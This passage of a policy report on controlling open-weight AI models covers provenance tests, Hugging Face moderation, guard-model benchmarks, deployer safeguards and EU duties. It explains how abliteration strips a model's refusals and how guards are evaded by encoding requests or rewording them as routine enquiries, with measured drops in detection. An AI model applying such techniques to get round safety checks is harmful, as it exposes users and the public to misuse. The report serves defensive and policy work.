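A match multiplies the odds of copying by 0.9/0.0001, or 9,000. For a model picked at random, the odds before the test are 50 to 1,999,950, and a match raises them only to about 0.22 to 1. If a former employee's account had already put the odds at 1 to 1, a match would raise them to 9,000 to 1.

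The exact weights test largely avoids this problem. At a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, two million comparisons would produce 0.0002 false matches on average, and the related models that Zhu and colleagues tested against Llama 2 scored far below that threshold. If the weights are available, an investigator should test them first, using the second version of the test if the architectures differ or someone may have rearranged the weights. If only the model's answers are available, the investigator should choose the controls and the threshold before seeing any results, then have someone else repeat the test with new prompts.

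### Two disputes over origin

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu-70B on Hugging Face, and people began to suspect that it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it and that Mistral had trained it starting from Meta's Llama 2. Because this origin was confirmed, the case is a useful check on the test that Zhu and colleagues later used to compare Miqu with Llama 2 70B. They got a p-value too small for the computer to represent. Two other models of the same size and architecture had p-values of 0.54 and 0.57, as unrelated models should. The test evidently worked even though the leaked version of Miqu was quantized.

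In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group had measured the standard deviation of the attention weights (the ones that let a model relate each token to earlier ones) in each layer. The pattern across the layers had a correlation of 0.927 with Qwen's. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model, and said that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Critics of the analysis said that the same calculation gave high correlations for models with no known connection.

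The critics' objection is serious. If the spread of the weights tends to rise or fall with depth in most models, any two of them will correlate strongly, so a correlation of 0.927 means little without the scores of many unrelated pairs. The measure also reduces millions of weights in each layer to a few numbers and discards the order of the units, which is the evidence that makes the test by Zhu and colleagues powerful. The second version of that test can compare models with different architectures and would have been a much better basis for the accusation.

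Even proof that Huawei's model was derived from Qwen 2.5 14B would not have shown that Huawei lacked the right to use Qwen, because Alibaba had released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

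## What hosting platforms can check, restrict and remove

These tests of origin need to cover millions of models, and the companies that store the files are in the best position to run them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the main barrier is likely to be building such tools into the platforms that distribute models, more than improving the tools.

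Most people get open-weight models from a handful of sites. The dominant one, Hugging Face, hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026 (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*). In September, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive said Hugging Face had more than 18 million users (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). After a model's release, a platform can still set conditions for anyone who has not yet downloaded it. Tse and colleagues therefore count distribution platforms, along with deployers, as the main remaining points of control.

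### The rules in late 2026

Hugging Face's content policy dates from April 2025, and that version was still in force in August 2026, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. It also bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that people could use it to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material (ConductAtlas, 2026).

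Hugging Face's policy does not mention models whose safeguards have been removed. When 404 Media examined it in 2025, the policy did not explicitly forbid models that recreate a real person's likeness either. Hugging Face can still act against both, because it reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories, with consent as a core value. The company explained in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that it emphasised consent because the law was still changing.

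GitHub bans projects intended to make sexual images of people without their consent. According to GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, its moderators judge a project by its configuration, marketing, documentation and links, and by the support its maintainers give. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models of real people in May 2025.

ModelScope is the main Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell downloaders about risks and their own security duties, and specify prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues cite this as a recommendation, so platforms must decide how to check compliance and enforce the rules.

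### What a platform can check at upload

Python's pickle format, common among older models, lets a model file include hidden instructions that run as soon as someone loads it, so a malicious uploader could steal passwords from anyone who tries the model. A scanner looks for such instructions without loading the file. Hugging Face has partnered with the security company Protect AI to do this, and users can see the results before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. A clean result means that the scanner found nothing dangerous in the file's code, but the model may still write ransomware if asked.

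A platform can also refuse uploads that lack a model card, a licence or a declared base model. Hugging Face makes the `base_model` field optional, which is one reason licence restrictions disappear quickly from derivatives. Xu and colleagues suggest that platforms keep their own register of which models were derived from which, so that the record no longer depends on what uploaders disclose.

Requiring uploaders to declare a parent model would also make false declarations easier to catch. The platform would only need to compare the upload with its declared parent, instead of searching two million models for an unknown one. If the two sets of weights look independent, the platform can ask the uploader to explain.

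### Gating downloads

A gate is a step people must complete before they can download a file. The weakest kind only requires them to accept terms, while a stronger kind requires the platform or uploader to check their identity. Hugging Face lets uploaders gate their models, and it lists gating among the measures it considers when users flag a model as high-risk.

Requiring users to accept conditions before they can download a model would protect the public only if the platform set those conditions itself. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in November 2026 one version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed had such a requirement. But an uploader who advertises that a model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests has little reason to turn anyone away.

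The platform would also have to apply the gate to copies. If it checks the identity of everyone who downloads a model but lets one of them post a quantized version without a gate, the check only inconveniences people who don't know about that version. The check still gives the platform a list of the first recipients, which may help investigators later, but it also collects personal data about many people who have done nothing wrong.

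### Sexual images of real people

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analysed thousands of downloadable model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai and found a large rise in those made to depict identifiable people.

Civitai's ban in May 2025 followed pressure from payment processors, which did not want to be associated with this material. The site deleted at least 50,000 models. Users organised on Discord to save them, and by July they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. Some shared a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. Users gave the copies names such as "Test model", so searching the site for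 a celebrity would not find them. A separate website let people look up a model's new address by its old name, link or SHA-256 hash.

That website suggests how Hugging Face could have found the copies. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had a spreadsheet with the hash of every deleted model. A platform that compares new uploads with such a list will catch every unaltered copy with very little effort. Uploaders could get round the check by changing a single bit of each file, but a shared list would still stop bulk copying by people who don't bother to do that.

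The deletions probably still did some good. If 404 Media's figure was nearly complete, only about a tenth of the models had reappeared on Hugging Face after two months, and casual users could no longer find them by name. Payment companies brought this about, which is uncomfortable because nobody appointed them to decide what people may publish. They also have much less influence over a site that doesn't depend on card payments for this kind of material.

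Besides storing files, Hugging Face hosts Spaces, small applications that run models in the browser, so people can use them without a powerful computer. In June 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin, of the non-profit AI Forensics, collected the most popular Spaces for 14 generative tasks and used a language model to read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked their outputs, and none checked users' requests. In a separate test, seven of the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces undressed a person in an AI-generated picture when given a simple instruction.

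The team then set up its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. The Spaces received 1,081 different requests in one week, of which 73% were sexual. Most of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% (about 50 requests) concerned a minor. Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the 73% as a minimum because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. The figure could also be too high, since someone who got an error may have tried again in different words, but either way such requests are far too common to treat as a rare abuse.

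Politicians responded quickly to the audit. France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter in which Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face what it reviewed before a Space went public and how many Spaces it had removed. The letter cites reported replies in which the company acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform.

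That may be true of live filtering, because each Space runs its own code and can handle requests in its own way. But Hugging Face could test whether each new image-editing Space can make such images before listing it, and hide those that can until their makers add a filter. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that runs this kind of test automatically, and had used it to find Spaces that could make them.

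### Models with their safeguards removed

"Abliteration" is now the best-known way to remove a model's refusals. Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal workings could determine whether it refused a request. Abliteration removes that part and leaves most of the model's other abilities intact. The American public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. In July, Stokel-Walker's count, which also included models tagged "uncensored" and "heretic", exceeded 6,500, or about one in 450 of the models on the platform.

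These counts rely on labels that uploaders chose. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the uncensored models that criminals use to run malicious services, and notes that such models are hard to identify among the vast number on Hugging Face. The counts also include many small models that could do little harm.

Hugging Face's enforcement looks inconsistent. In early October 2026 it removed an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 with "for offensive cyber" in its name. The same uploader's other abliterated GLM-5.3, without those words in its name, was still available in November, as was an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro. Another uploader's derivative of GLM-5.3 also remained, although the uploader described it on its page as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked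 why it had removed only the first model.

The platform may be distinguishing models that people promote for attacks from models that answer any request. That distinction matches its ban on models *designed* for attacks, and it is easy to apply because moderators only have to read the page. But if two models have much the same abilities, a rule based on descriptions mostly leads uploaders to write blander ones, as the people who saved Civitai's models were already doing.

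### Dividing up the work of testing

Hugging Face gained about 2,800 models a day, net of deletions, between October 2025, when Xu and colleagues counted its models, and July 2026. Nobody could test all of these the way CAISI tests a frontier model. AISI reported a cost of $46 for one attempt at a simulated network attack. At that price, ten attempts for each new model would cost $1.3 million a day, or about $470 million a year.

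A cheap first screen would greatly reduce the cost of testing. The calculations below assume that a processor costs $4 an hour, the short test takes five minutes on one processor, and only models with more than 100 downloads get full tests. Erfan and colleagues found 97,940 such models, about 3.4% of the total.

| Stage | Models a day | What happens | Computing cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| File checks | 2,800 | Scan for malicious code, compare hashes with removed files, require a card and parent | Very small |
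| Short test | 2,800 | Send 50 harmful requests, or try one forbidden image edit | About $930 |
| Human review | About 34 | Read the page and the answers, then approve, hide, gate or remove | Mostly staff time |
| Full test | About 95 | Ten attempts at a demanding task | About $44,000 |

If one upload in 450 has had its safeguards removed, and the short test catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, there would be 34 models to review each day. About six would have had their safeguards removed, and the other 28 would be false alarms. A small team could handle that many reviews. The whole scheme would cost roughly $16 million a year in computing, which seems affordable for a company that Nvidia valued at nearly $13 billion.

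The real figures could be much worse. Very large models need many processors for even a short test. A model that never had safety training will also answer harmful requests, so the screen should compare each derivative with its parent and flag a large fall in refusals. In many countries, a platform can't lawfully test whether an image model can produce child abuse imagery by trying to generate it, so it has to infer the risk from tests with artificial pictures of adults.

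Download counts are also an imperfect guide to danger. By the time a model qualifies for a full test, it has already been downloaded a hundred times, and an uploader could keep each count low by posting the same weights under ten names. The platform should therefore add up downloads across near-identical files and fully test derivatives of the most capable base models straight away. Quantized copies of a model it has already tested can usually wait.

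### Acting on a report

Short of deleting a flagged model, Hugging Face says it may lower the model's visibility, ask the owner to make it private, gate it or disable access. Users can also propose a "not for all audiences" label, which adds a warning before the page opens. The model's owner has to accept the proposal, so the label helps only when the uploader was careless rather than hostile.

Moderators can confirm some breaches from a model's filename, with little or no testing. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of explicitly named models on the platform for making pornographic images of female celebrities, which the content policy forbids.

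Removing one file is not enough if its derivatives have the same fault. A platform that takes derivatives seriously could proceed like this:

1. Suspend downloads of the reported model while someone reviews it, and keep a private copy as evidence where the law allows.
2. Search for files with the same hash and suspend those as well.
3. Follow the declared links to every derivative, including derivatives of derivatives.
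4. Compare weights with other models of the same architecture to find derivatives that declare no parent.
5. Repeat the test that revealed the fault on each derivative. Some may have fixed it, and a merged model may never have had it.
6. Remove those that fail, tell their owners why, allow an appeal and add the hashes to a list shared with other platforms.

Without the weight comparison in step 4, a platform would miss many derivatives. If 40% of derivatives declare their parent, roughly the share that the count by Horwitz and colleagues suggests, a platform that follows only declared links finds 40% of the first generation. It finds 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the second generation, because both links must be declared.

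When a derivative model is faulty, platforms normally keep hosting its parent. Deleting GLM-5.3 because somebody abliterated it (edited its weights to suppress refusals) would take the model away from every honest user of the platform over a change that anyone could make to almost any open-weight model.

### Research models

Strict rules will catch some legitimate work. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, argues that most demand for models with refusals removed comes from research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that these models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities but thinks distributing them freely creates obvious risks. Refusals hampered Hugging Face's own investigators after the July 2026 break-in.

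A similar argument arose when GitHub introduced its rule on deepfake tools. In public comments on GitHub, the developer of the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab wrote that his project faced removal in three days. He warned that such removals would drive researchers underground and leave nothing to train deepfake detectors on. GitHub replied that good-faith research is welcome. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), GitHub had promised to distinguish misuse from legitimate dual use and to respond proportionately.

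Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits of models without safeguards outweigh the risks. Arditi is torn, and would like researchers to find ways to customise models without removing nearly every restriction. In the meantime, having platforms control access to abliterated versions of the most capable models seems a reasonable compromise, since a security researcher can put up with an identity check and a day's wait. Such checks don't seem worth the trouble for small models.

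### Platforms as private regulators

A company that controls most distribution can make political decisions without explaining them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the platform had removed models that imitated the Chinese president singing, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models cited a ban on political uses in the terms of separate software and the company's own rule against impersonation without consent. Both reasons seem to apply to the Biden models too.

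The sale to Nvidia adds a conflict of interest because Nvidia publishes its own open-weight models. Huang promised that Hugging Face would support models from every builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware. That is reassuring about who may use the platform, but users also need to know how it decides what to remove. If Hugging Face published its reasons for removals and regular counts by category, and allowed appeals to someone outside the company, users could judge whether it treats competitors and politicians alike.

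Concentration also creates a security risk. In the July break-in, attackers ran code on Hugging Face's processing machines, collected cloud credentials and moved into other internal systems, according to ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent*. An intruder with enough access might be able to replace a popular model's files, so downloaders have good reason to check the publisher's signature instead of trusting the site.

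### Moving elsewhere

The most common objection is that anyone who wants a banned model will find it somewhere else. Civitai's users found banned models on another ordinary platform with looser rules. Shared rules and hash lists would make this harder among the large sites, but not on peer-to-peer networks, where users send files directly to one another. 0dev's *Torrenting emerges as a legal decentralized alternative for downloading AI models* promotes torrents partly as protection against censorship and policy changes under Hugging Face's new owner.

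How well peer-to-peer sharing works depends on the size of the file. On a home connection that uploads 50 megabits a second, sending someone a 200-megabyte add-on for an image generator takes 32 seconds, while sending GLM-5.3's 753 gigabytes takes about 33 hours. Peer-to-peer sharing can therefore readily replace hosting platforms for the small models that people use to make sexual images. It is a much poorer substitute for platforms that host the largest language models, unless enough people with fast connections keep copies online.

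Some torrents also depend on the central platform. One service that 0dev describes, llama.garden, uses Hugging Face as a permanent source for the files it lists. If Hugging Face deleted a model, its torrent would last only as long as other users kept sharing the files.

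## Safeguards run by deployers and inference providers

When a platform deletes a model, the copies already running on other people's servers keep working. Whoever runs a copy controls which requests reach it, which tools it can use and what records are kept. A bank that builds a chatbot on a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro hosted by an inference provider, for example, shares that control with the provider.

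Anyone running a private copy of a model can leave these safeguards out. The UK AI Security Institute still considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as ready-made components for companies building products.

### From a written policy to a decision

A guard model is a language model trained to label text instead of answering it. It can check a request before the main model receives it and the answer before the user sees it. The surrounding software then blocks the text, lets it through or refers it to a person.

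Many guards, including Meta's Llama Guard, come with fixed definitions of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy along with each piece of text, so a deployer can change the rules without retraining anything. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy in four parts. For a pharmacy's chatbot, they might look like this:

- **Instructions:** return 1 if the message breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't.
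- **Definitions:** what counts as a medicine, an overdose and a safe dose.
- **Criteria:** asking how much of a drug would hurt somebody breaks the policy, while asking for the maximum daily dose does not.
- **Examples:** four to six short messages close to that boundary, with their correct labels.

The guard receives the policy and the customer's message, works through the rules in a separate stream of text, and returns a label. The label is fastest to produce as a bare 0 or 1, but adding a rule number and a short reason helps a human reviewer. OpenAI recommends that policies avoid words such as "generally", state which rule takes precedence in a conflict, and send unclear cases to a person. In early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best.

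Checking many policies at once is harder. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard got every label right for only 46.3% of inputs. One wrong label makes the whole input count as a failure, so accuracy on each policy can be much higher. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, about 93% accuracy on each would give the same result (0.926^10 ≈ 0.46).

When OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the guard models output a forbidden phrase, the larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. OpenAI considers this less important for a model that isn't meant for chat, but a deployer should still include such attempts in its own tests because a guard processes whatever a hostile user writes.

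gpt-oss-safeguard is also slow and expensive to run on everything. With a similar internal model, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the text worth checking, and sometimes completes the check after the user has received the answer. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate. A guard that takes a written policy therefore suits deployers with unusual rules and few examples. Those without the staff to write a policy can start from a published one, such as OpenAI's set for teenagers, which covers areas such as violent content, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay.

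### How much harm guards catch, and what they block by mistake

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guards on 1,993 requests in English and Chinese. They also tested the guards on the reasoning and answers of four small models, two of which had had their refusals removed. A majority vote of three large models determined what counted as harmful.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of harmful text that a guard flags with the share of flagged text that is harmful.

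| Guard model | Requests | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91 | 83 | 84 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88 | 76 | 84 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88 | 84 | 86 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87 | 80 | 81 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73 | 63 | 66 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67 | 51 | 63 |

The model's reasoning was the hardest to judge. It can contain dangerous details even when the final answer is a refusal, so a product that displays the reasoning needs to screen it as well as the answer.

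In a test where 57% of requests were harmful, PolyGuard missed 9.6% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the harmless ones. Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of its alarms would be false. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 500 are harmful. At the same error rates, PolyGuard would catch about 450 of the harmful requests and also flag about 9,100 harmless ones, so 95% of its alarms would be false.

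A deployer with those numbers shouldn't block everything the guard flags. It could instead send flagged requests to a slower guard or have the main model answer them more cautiously. False alarms can do damage, as Hugging Face found while investigating its break-in.

Attackers can also hide a request from a guard by encoding it, for example by shifting every letter along the alphabet. YuFeng-XGuard's score fell to 35 and PolyGuard's to 30 on answers to encoded requests. Most products don't need to accept encoded text, so a simple rule that rejects it may work better than a more sophisticated guard.

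Guards often have a setting for how cautious to be. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and its strict setting treats controversial text as unsafe. On one multilingual test reported in *SingGuard* (2026), moving from the loose to the strict setting raised the share of harmful requests caught from 35% to 83%, while the share of alarms that were correct fell only from 98% to 90%. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports the opposite result on other multilingual data, where the loose setting averaged 87.1 and the strict one 78.9. Both sets of tests come from makers of rival guards, but the results more likely differ because the test sets define harm differently. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also notes that safety policies are inconsistent across guards and benchmarks.

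The choice of test can matter more than the choice of guard. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 caught 92% of the harmful material in one multilingual test and 38% in another. It also reports an F1 score of 0.96 for Qwen3Guard on a test called MultiJail, while *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.77 for the same guard on a test of the same name. Different settings might explain the gap, but a buyer who saw only one of these figures would think it more certain than it is.

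*BabelSafe* also contains the most discouraging results. Zhao, Chen and colleagues took rules from 17 regulatory sources, such as laws and official guidelines, and wrote requests that broke them in 13 language settings. They then reworded the requests to sound like routine professional or official enquiries. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 44% of the plain requests and 4% of the reworded ones. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94% of the plain requests and 72% of the reworded ones, but it also flagged 27% of harmless plain requests.

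The comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard, because the researchers gave it the relevant rule with each request. Some of the rules also concern how companies develop AI, which a general-purpose guard was not designed to enforce. The researchers were also presenting their own guard, which was trained on similar data and did best. Even so, a deployer whose rules differ from a guard's built-in categories should expect the guard to miss most breaches of those rules.

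### Languages

Qwen3Guard's makers report that it covers 119 languages. But *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that multilingual guards learn largely from machine translations of English safety data. Guards are weaker mostly in languages with little training data. In *TRACE*, nearly all the guards did better in Chinese than in English. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), a Qwen guard agreed with human judges on all 50 Korean cases but only 35 of 50 Swahili ones.

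In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested guards on conversations in ten African languages. They based the conversations on questions from doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries, then translated them by machine and discarded poor translations. The table shows F1 scores.

| Guard model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
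|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50 | 45 | 38 |

A deployer using gpt-oss-safeguard in Yoruba or Zulu should therefore probably keep the policy in English. Larger or specialised guards aren't necessarily better. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model, scored 88 with an English policy, higher than every guard in the study.

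### Limiting what the model can do

A guard has to detect harm in order to block it, whereas a limit on a model's tools works however a request is worded. If a pharmacy's AI assistant can read stock levels but has no access to patient records, no message in any language will get it to reveal them.

This matters most for agents, which take in emails and web pages that strangers wrote. A deployer that chooses a cheap model with weak resistance to hijacking, as DeepSeek's had in CAISI's 2025 tests, can compensate by narrowing its permissions:

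- give the agent its own account, with access only to the files the task needs
- let it read freely but ask a person before it pays, deletes or publishes
- restrict which addresses it can contact and how many messages it can send in an hour
- issue credentials that expire when the task ends

Every limit makes an agent somewhat less useful. If an agent asks for approval forty times a day, its supervisor will soon approve everything without looking, so it is better to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo.

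### What an inference provider can add

An inference provider sees every request from an account, which can reveal far more than a single request. Suppose a guard with PolyGuard's error rates checks 100 requests from each customer. A customer who makes only harmless requests would trigger nine alarms on average, and about one in 1,600 such customers would reach 20. A customer who makes 30 harmful requests among the 100 would trigger about 33 alarms. If the provider reviewed accounts with 20 or more alarms, it would therefore catch nearly all customers like the second and review few who make only harmless requests.

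The calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random, but a nurse or a security researcher will trigger them repeatedly for the same innocent reason. A person should therefore review the account before the provider closes it.

Closing an account achieves little if the customer can open another in a minute. Identity checks make it harder for that customer to return, but they also collect personal data from every other customer. A sensible compromise is to ask for little identification from someone testing a small model and much more from someone who wants to run a strong hacking model in bulk.

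How many providers do any of this is unclear. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the West Point military academy, calls for obligations that follow the supply chain to inference providers. (Legal duties are a separate matter from what providers can do voluntarily.)

Filters that only some providers adopt can reduce accidental harm but won't stop a determined user. Suppose 100 providers have equal numbers of customers, and each provider that filters stops 90% of harmful exchanges. People who cause harm by accident don't choose a provider for its lack of filters, so they are spread evenly across all 100. A determined user keeps trying providers at random until they find one without a filter.

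| Providers that filter | Accidental harm stopped | Average number of providers a determined user must try |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45% | 2 |
| 90 | 81% | 9 |
| 99 | 89% | About 50 |
| 100 | 90% | No unfiltered provider exists |

If 90 providers filter and ten do not, the filters cover most accidental harm, but a determined user can find one of the ten in an afternoon or through a forum post. Persuading those ten to filter would add only nine percentage points of protection against accidents, but it would help much more against deliberate misuse. A determined user could still try to trick a filter or run the model themselves.

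Running a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro independently takes at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, even at 4 bits per weight. At $4 an hour per processor, that would cost $72 an hour. A company that rents out bare processors normally doesn't see what its customers ask their models. So filtering by inference providers mainly reduces accidents, impulsive misuse and misuse by people without the skill to set up their own servers. It can help a teenager who asks a homework app about self-harm, or stop someone from making a fake nude from a classmate's photo on a whim, but it will delay a well-funded group only slightly.

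### When harmless fine-tuning weakens a model

A deployer can damage a model's safeguards without meaning to. If every fine-tuning example shows a helpful answer, nothing in the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse.

Even gpt-oss-safeguard shows some of this effect. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning gpt-oss to classify content, then tested both as chatbots. On difficult conversations about self-harm instructions, the share of acceptable answers from the larger model fell from 91% to 83%. For the smaller model, the share fell from 74% to 66% on violent wrongdoing but rose from 87% to 97% on sexual content involving minors. An overall average could therefore hide a serious loss in one category.

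Measuring such a loss takes a reasonable number of requests. Suppose the base model refuses 95% of 200 harmful requests and the fine-tuned version refuses 85%:

z = (0.95 − 0.85) / √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.10 / 0.03 ≈ 3.3

A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand tests. With 20 requests, the same percentages would give a z-score of about 1, which could easily be due to chance.

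### A deployer's procedure

1. **Identify the exact version.** Record the hash of the weights, the precision, the settings and the base model, and check the publisher's signature if there is one. When renting, ask the provider which version it serves and whether it will announce changes.
2. **Test after any change.** Compare the base model with the fine-tuned one on the same harmful requests, category by category and in every language that customers use. Include harmless requests that sound alarming. If refusals have weakened, add examples of good refusals to the training data and test again.
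3. **Narrow the permissions.** Do this before choosing a guard, because a model that can do less needs less screening.
4. **Choose a guard and set it.** Label a few hundred messages from the product itself, run two or three guards on them, and compare misses and false alarms at each setting. Decide beforehand how many false alarms the staff can review. For the service above, 9,100 a day at one minute each would take about 19 people working eight-hour days.
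5. **Log enough to reconstruct a failure.** Keep the versions of the model, guard and policy with each decision, along with any tools the model used. Store the text of conversations separately, restrict who can read it and delete it on a fixed date.
6. **Subscribe to warnings.** Follow the model's publisher, the hosting platform, the guard's maker and the developers of the software that runs the model. Name one person who must read the warnings and can switch the system off.
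7. **Update, then repeat the tests.** A new version can fix one fault and introduce another, so try it on a small share of traffic first. Keep the old version ready in case the new one is worse, unless the old one is what the warning was about.

A small company could do a basic version of this in a few days. It is most likely to skip the last step, because problems with a model may not be apparent when nobody has tested it for months.

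### What nobody can see when deployments are scattered

A fault can be common overall but rare for each deployer. Suppose a medical model recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 20,000 answers. A clinic that receives 1,000 answers a day will see this about every 20 days and may attribute it to chance. If 500 such clinics use the model, it happens about 25 times a day.

Connecting those cases is difficult, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-4. The NIST report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said open-weight models were harder to monitor than others. Developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information, and logs are fragmented even within one distributed system. Some employees also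 use AI services through personal accounts that their employer can't see.

Incident reporting is no better organised. According to Rao and colleagues, no central body receives reports, each incident database has its own criteria, and much depends on what reaches the news. Participants also said that many organisations don't check for breaches of their terms of service, even though people can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material. The study collects practitioners' opinions and published findings, so it can't show how common each problem is. But the gaps it describes make the sixth step above harder, because a deployer has to follow several sources and may still miss a fault that other deployers know about.

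Companies have good reasons not to share raw logs. The logs contain personal data, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing them. Removing names isn't always enough, because the time and details of an incident can identify someone.

Some developers already publish summaries of user conversations. Anthropic's Clio groups conversations into broad patterns, but it can't establish what users intended, and more detailed summaries give users less privacy. It also covers only one company's users, whereas open-weight models need a method that works across many companies.

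Cryptography offers one. Suppose three providers have had 12, 7 and 31 reports of the same fault and don't want to reveal their own counts. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 400, 150 and 90, the providers might send:

12 + 400 + 150 = 562

7 − 400 + 90 = −303

31 − 150 − 90 = −209

The random numbers cancel out, so the three results add up to the true total of 50. The organisation adding them up cannot work out a provider's own count from any of them.

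There is little sign that inference providers have tried this for reports about open-weight models. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops tools for analysing data without exposing it, which could be a start. Providers would first have to agree on what counts as the same fault and record which version of the model produced it, which would be harder than the arithmetic.

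## Legal duties that apply after release

Running a guard model and sharing fault reports are voluntary unless the law requires them. A legal duty only works against a person or company that a regulator can find, question and fine. An open-weight model may have a developer in Beijing, a modifier known only by a username, a host in New York and a user in Leeds, and each rule reaches only some of them.

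### What the European Union requires of developers

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules for models in circulation. Its duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under their own name. This is a different role from that of an inference provider. Uploading weights for public download counts as placing a model on the market, even when the download is free. If a company uploads its model to Hugging Face, the provider is therefore the company, not Hugging Face.

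According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. Its provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
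- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

An open-source exemption removes the two documentation duties and the need for a representative. To qualify, the developer has to publish the weights and basic information about the model, and release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it without paying. MIT and Apache 2.0 licences qualify. Research-only licences don't, and neither do licences that make companies with very many users ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do. Z.ai's reported condition for GLM-5.3 might fail for a similar reason. The Commission allows narrow, proportionate safety restrictions, so a licence that bans weapons work would probably qualify, but one with a long list of restrictions that also covers medical and legal uses seems less likely to.

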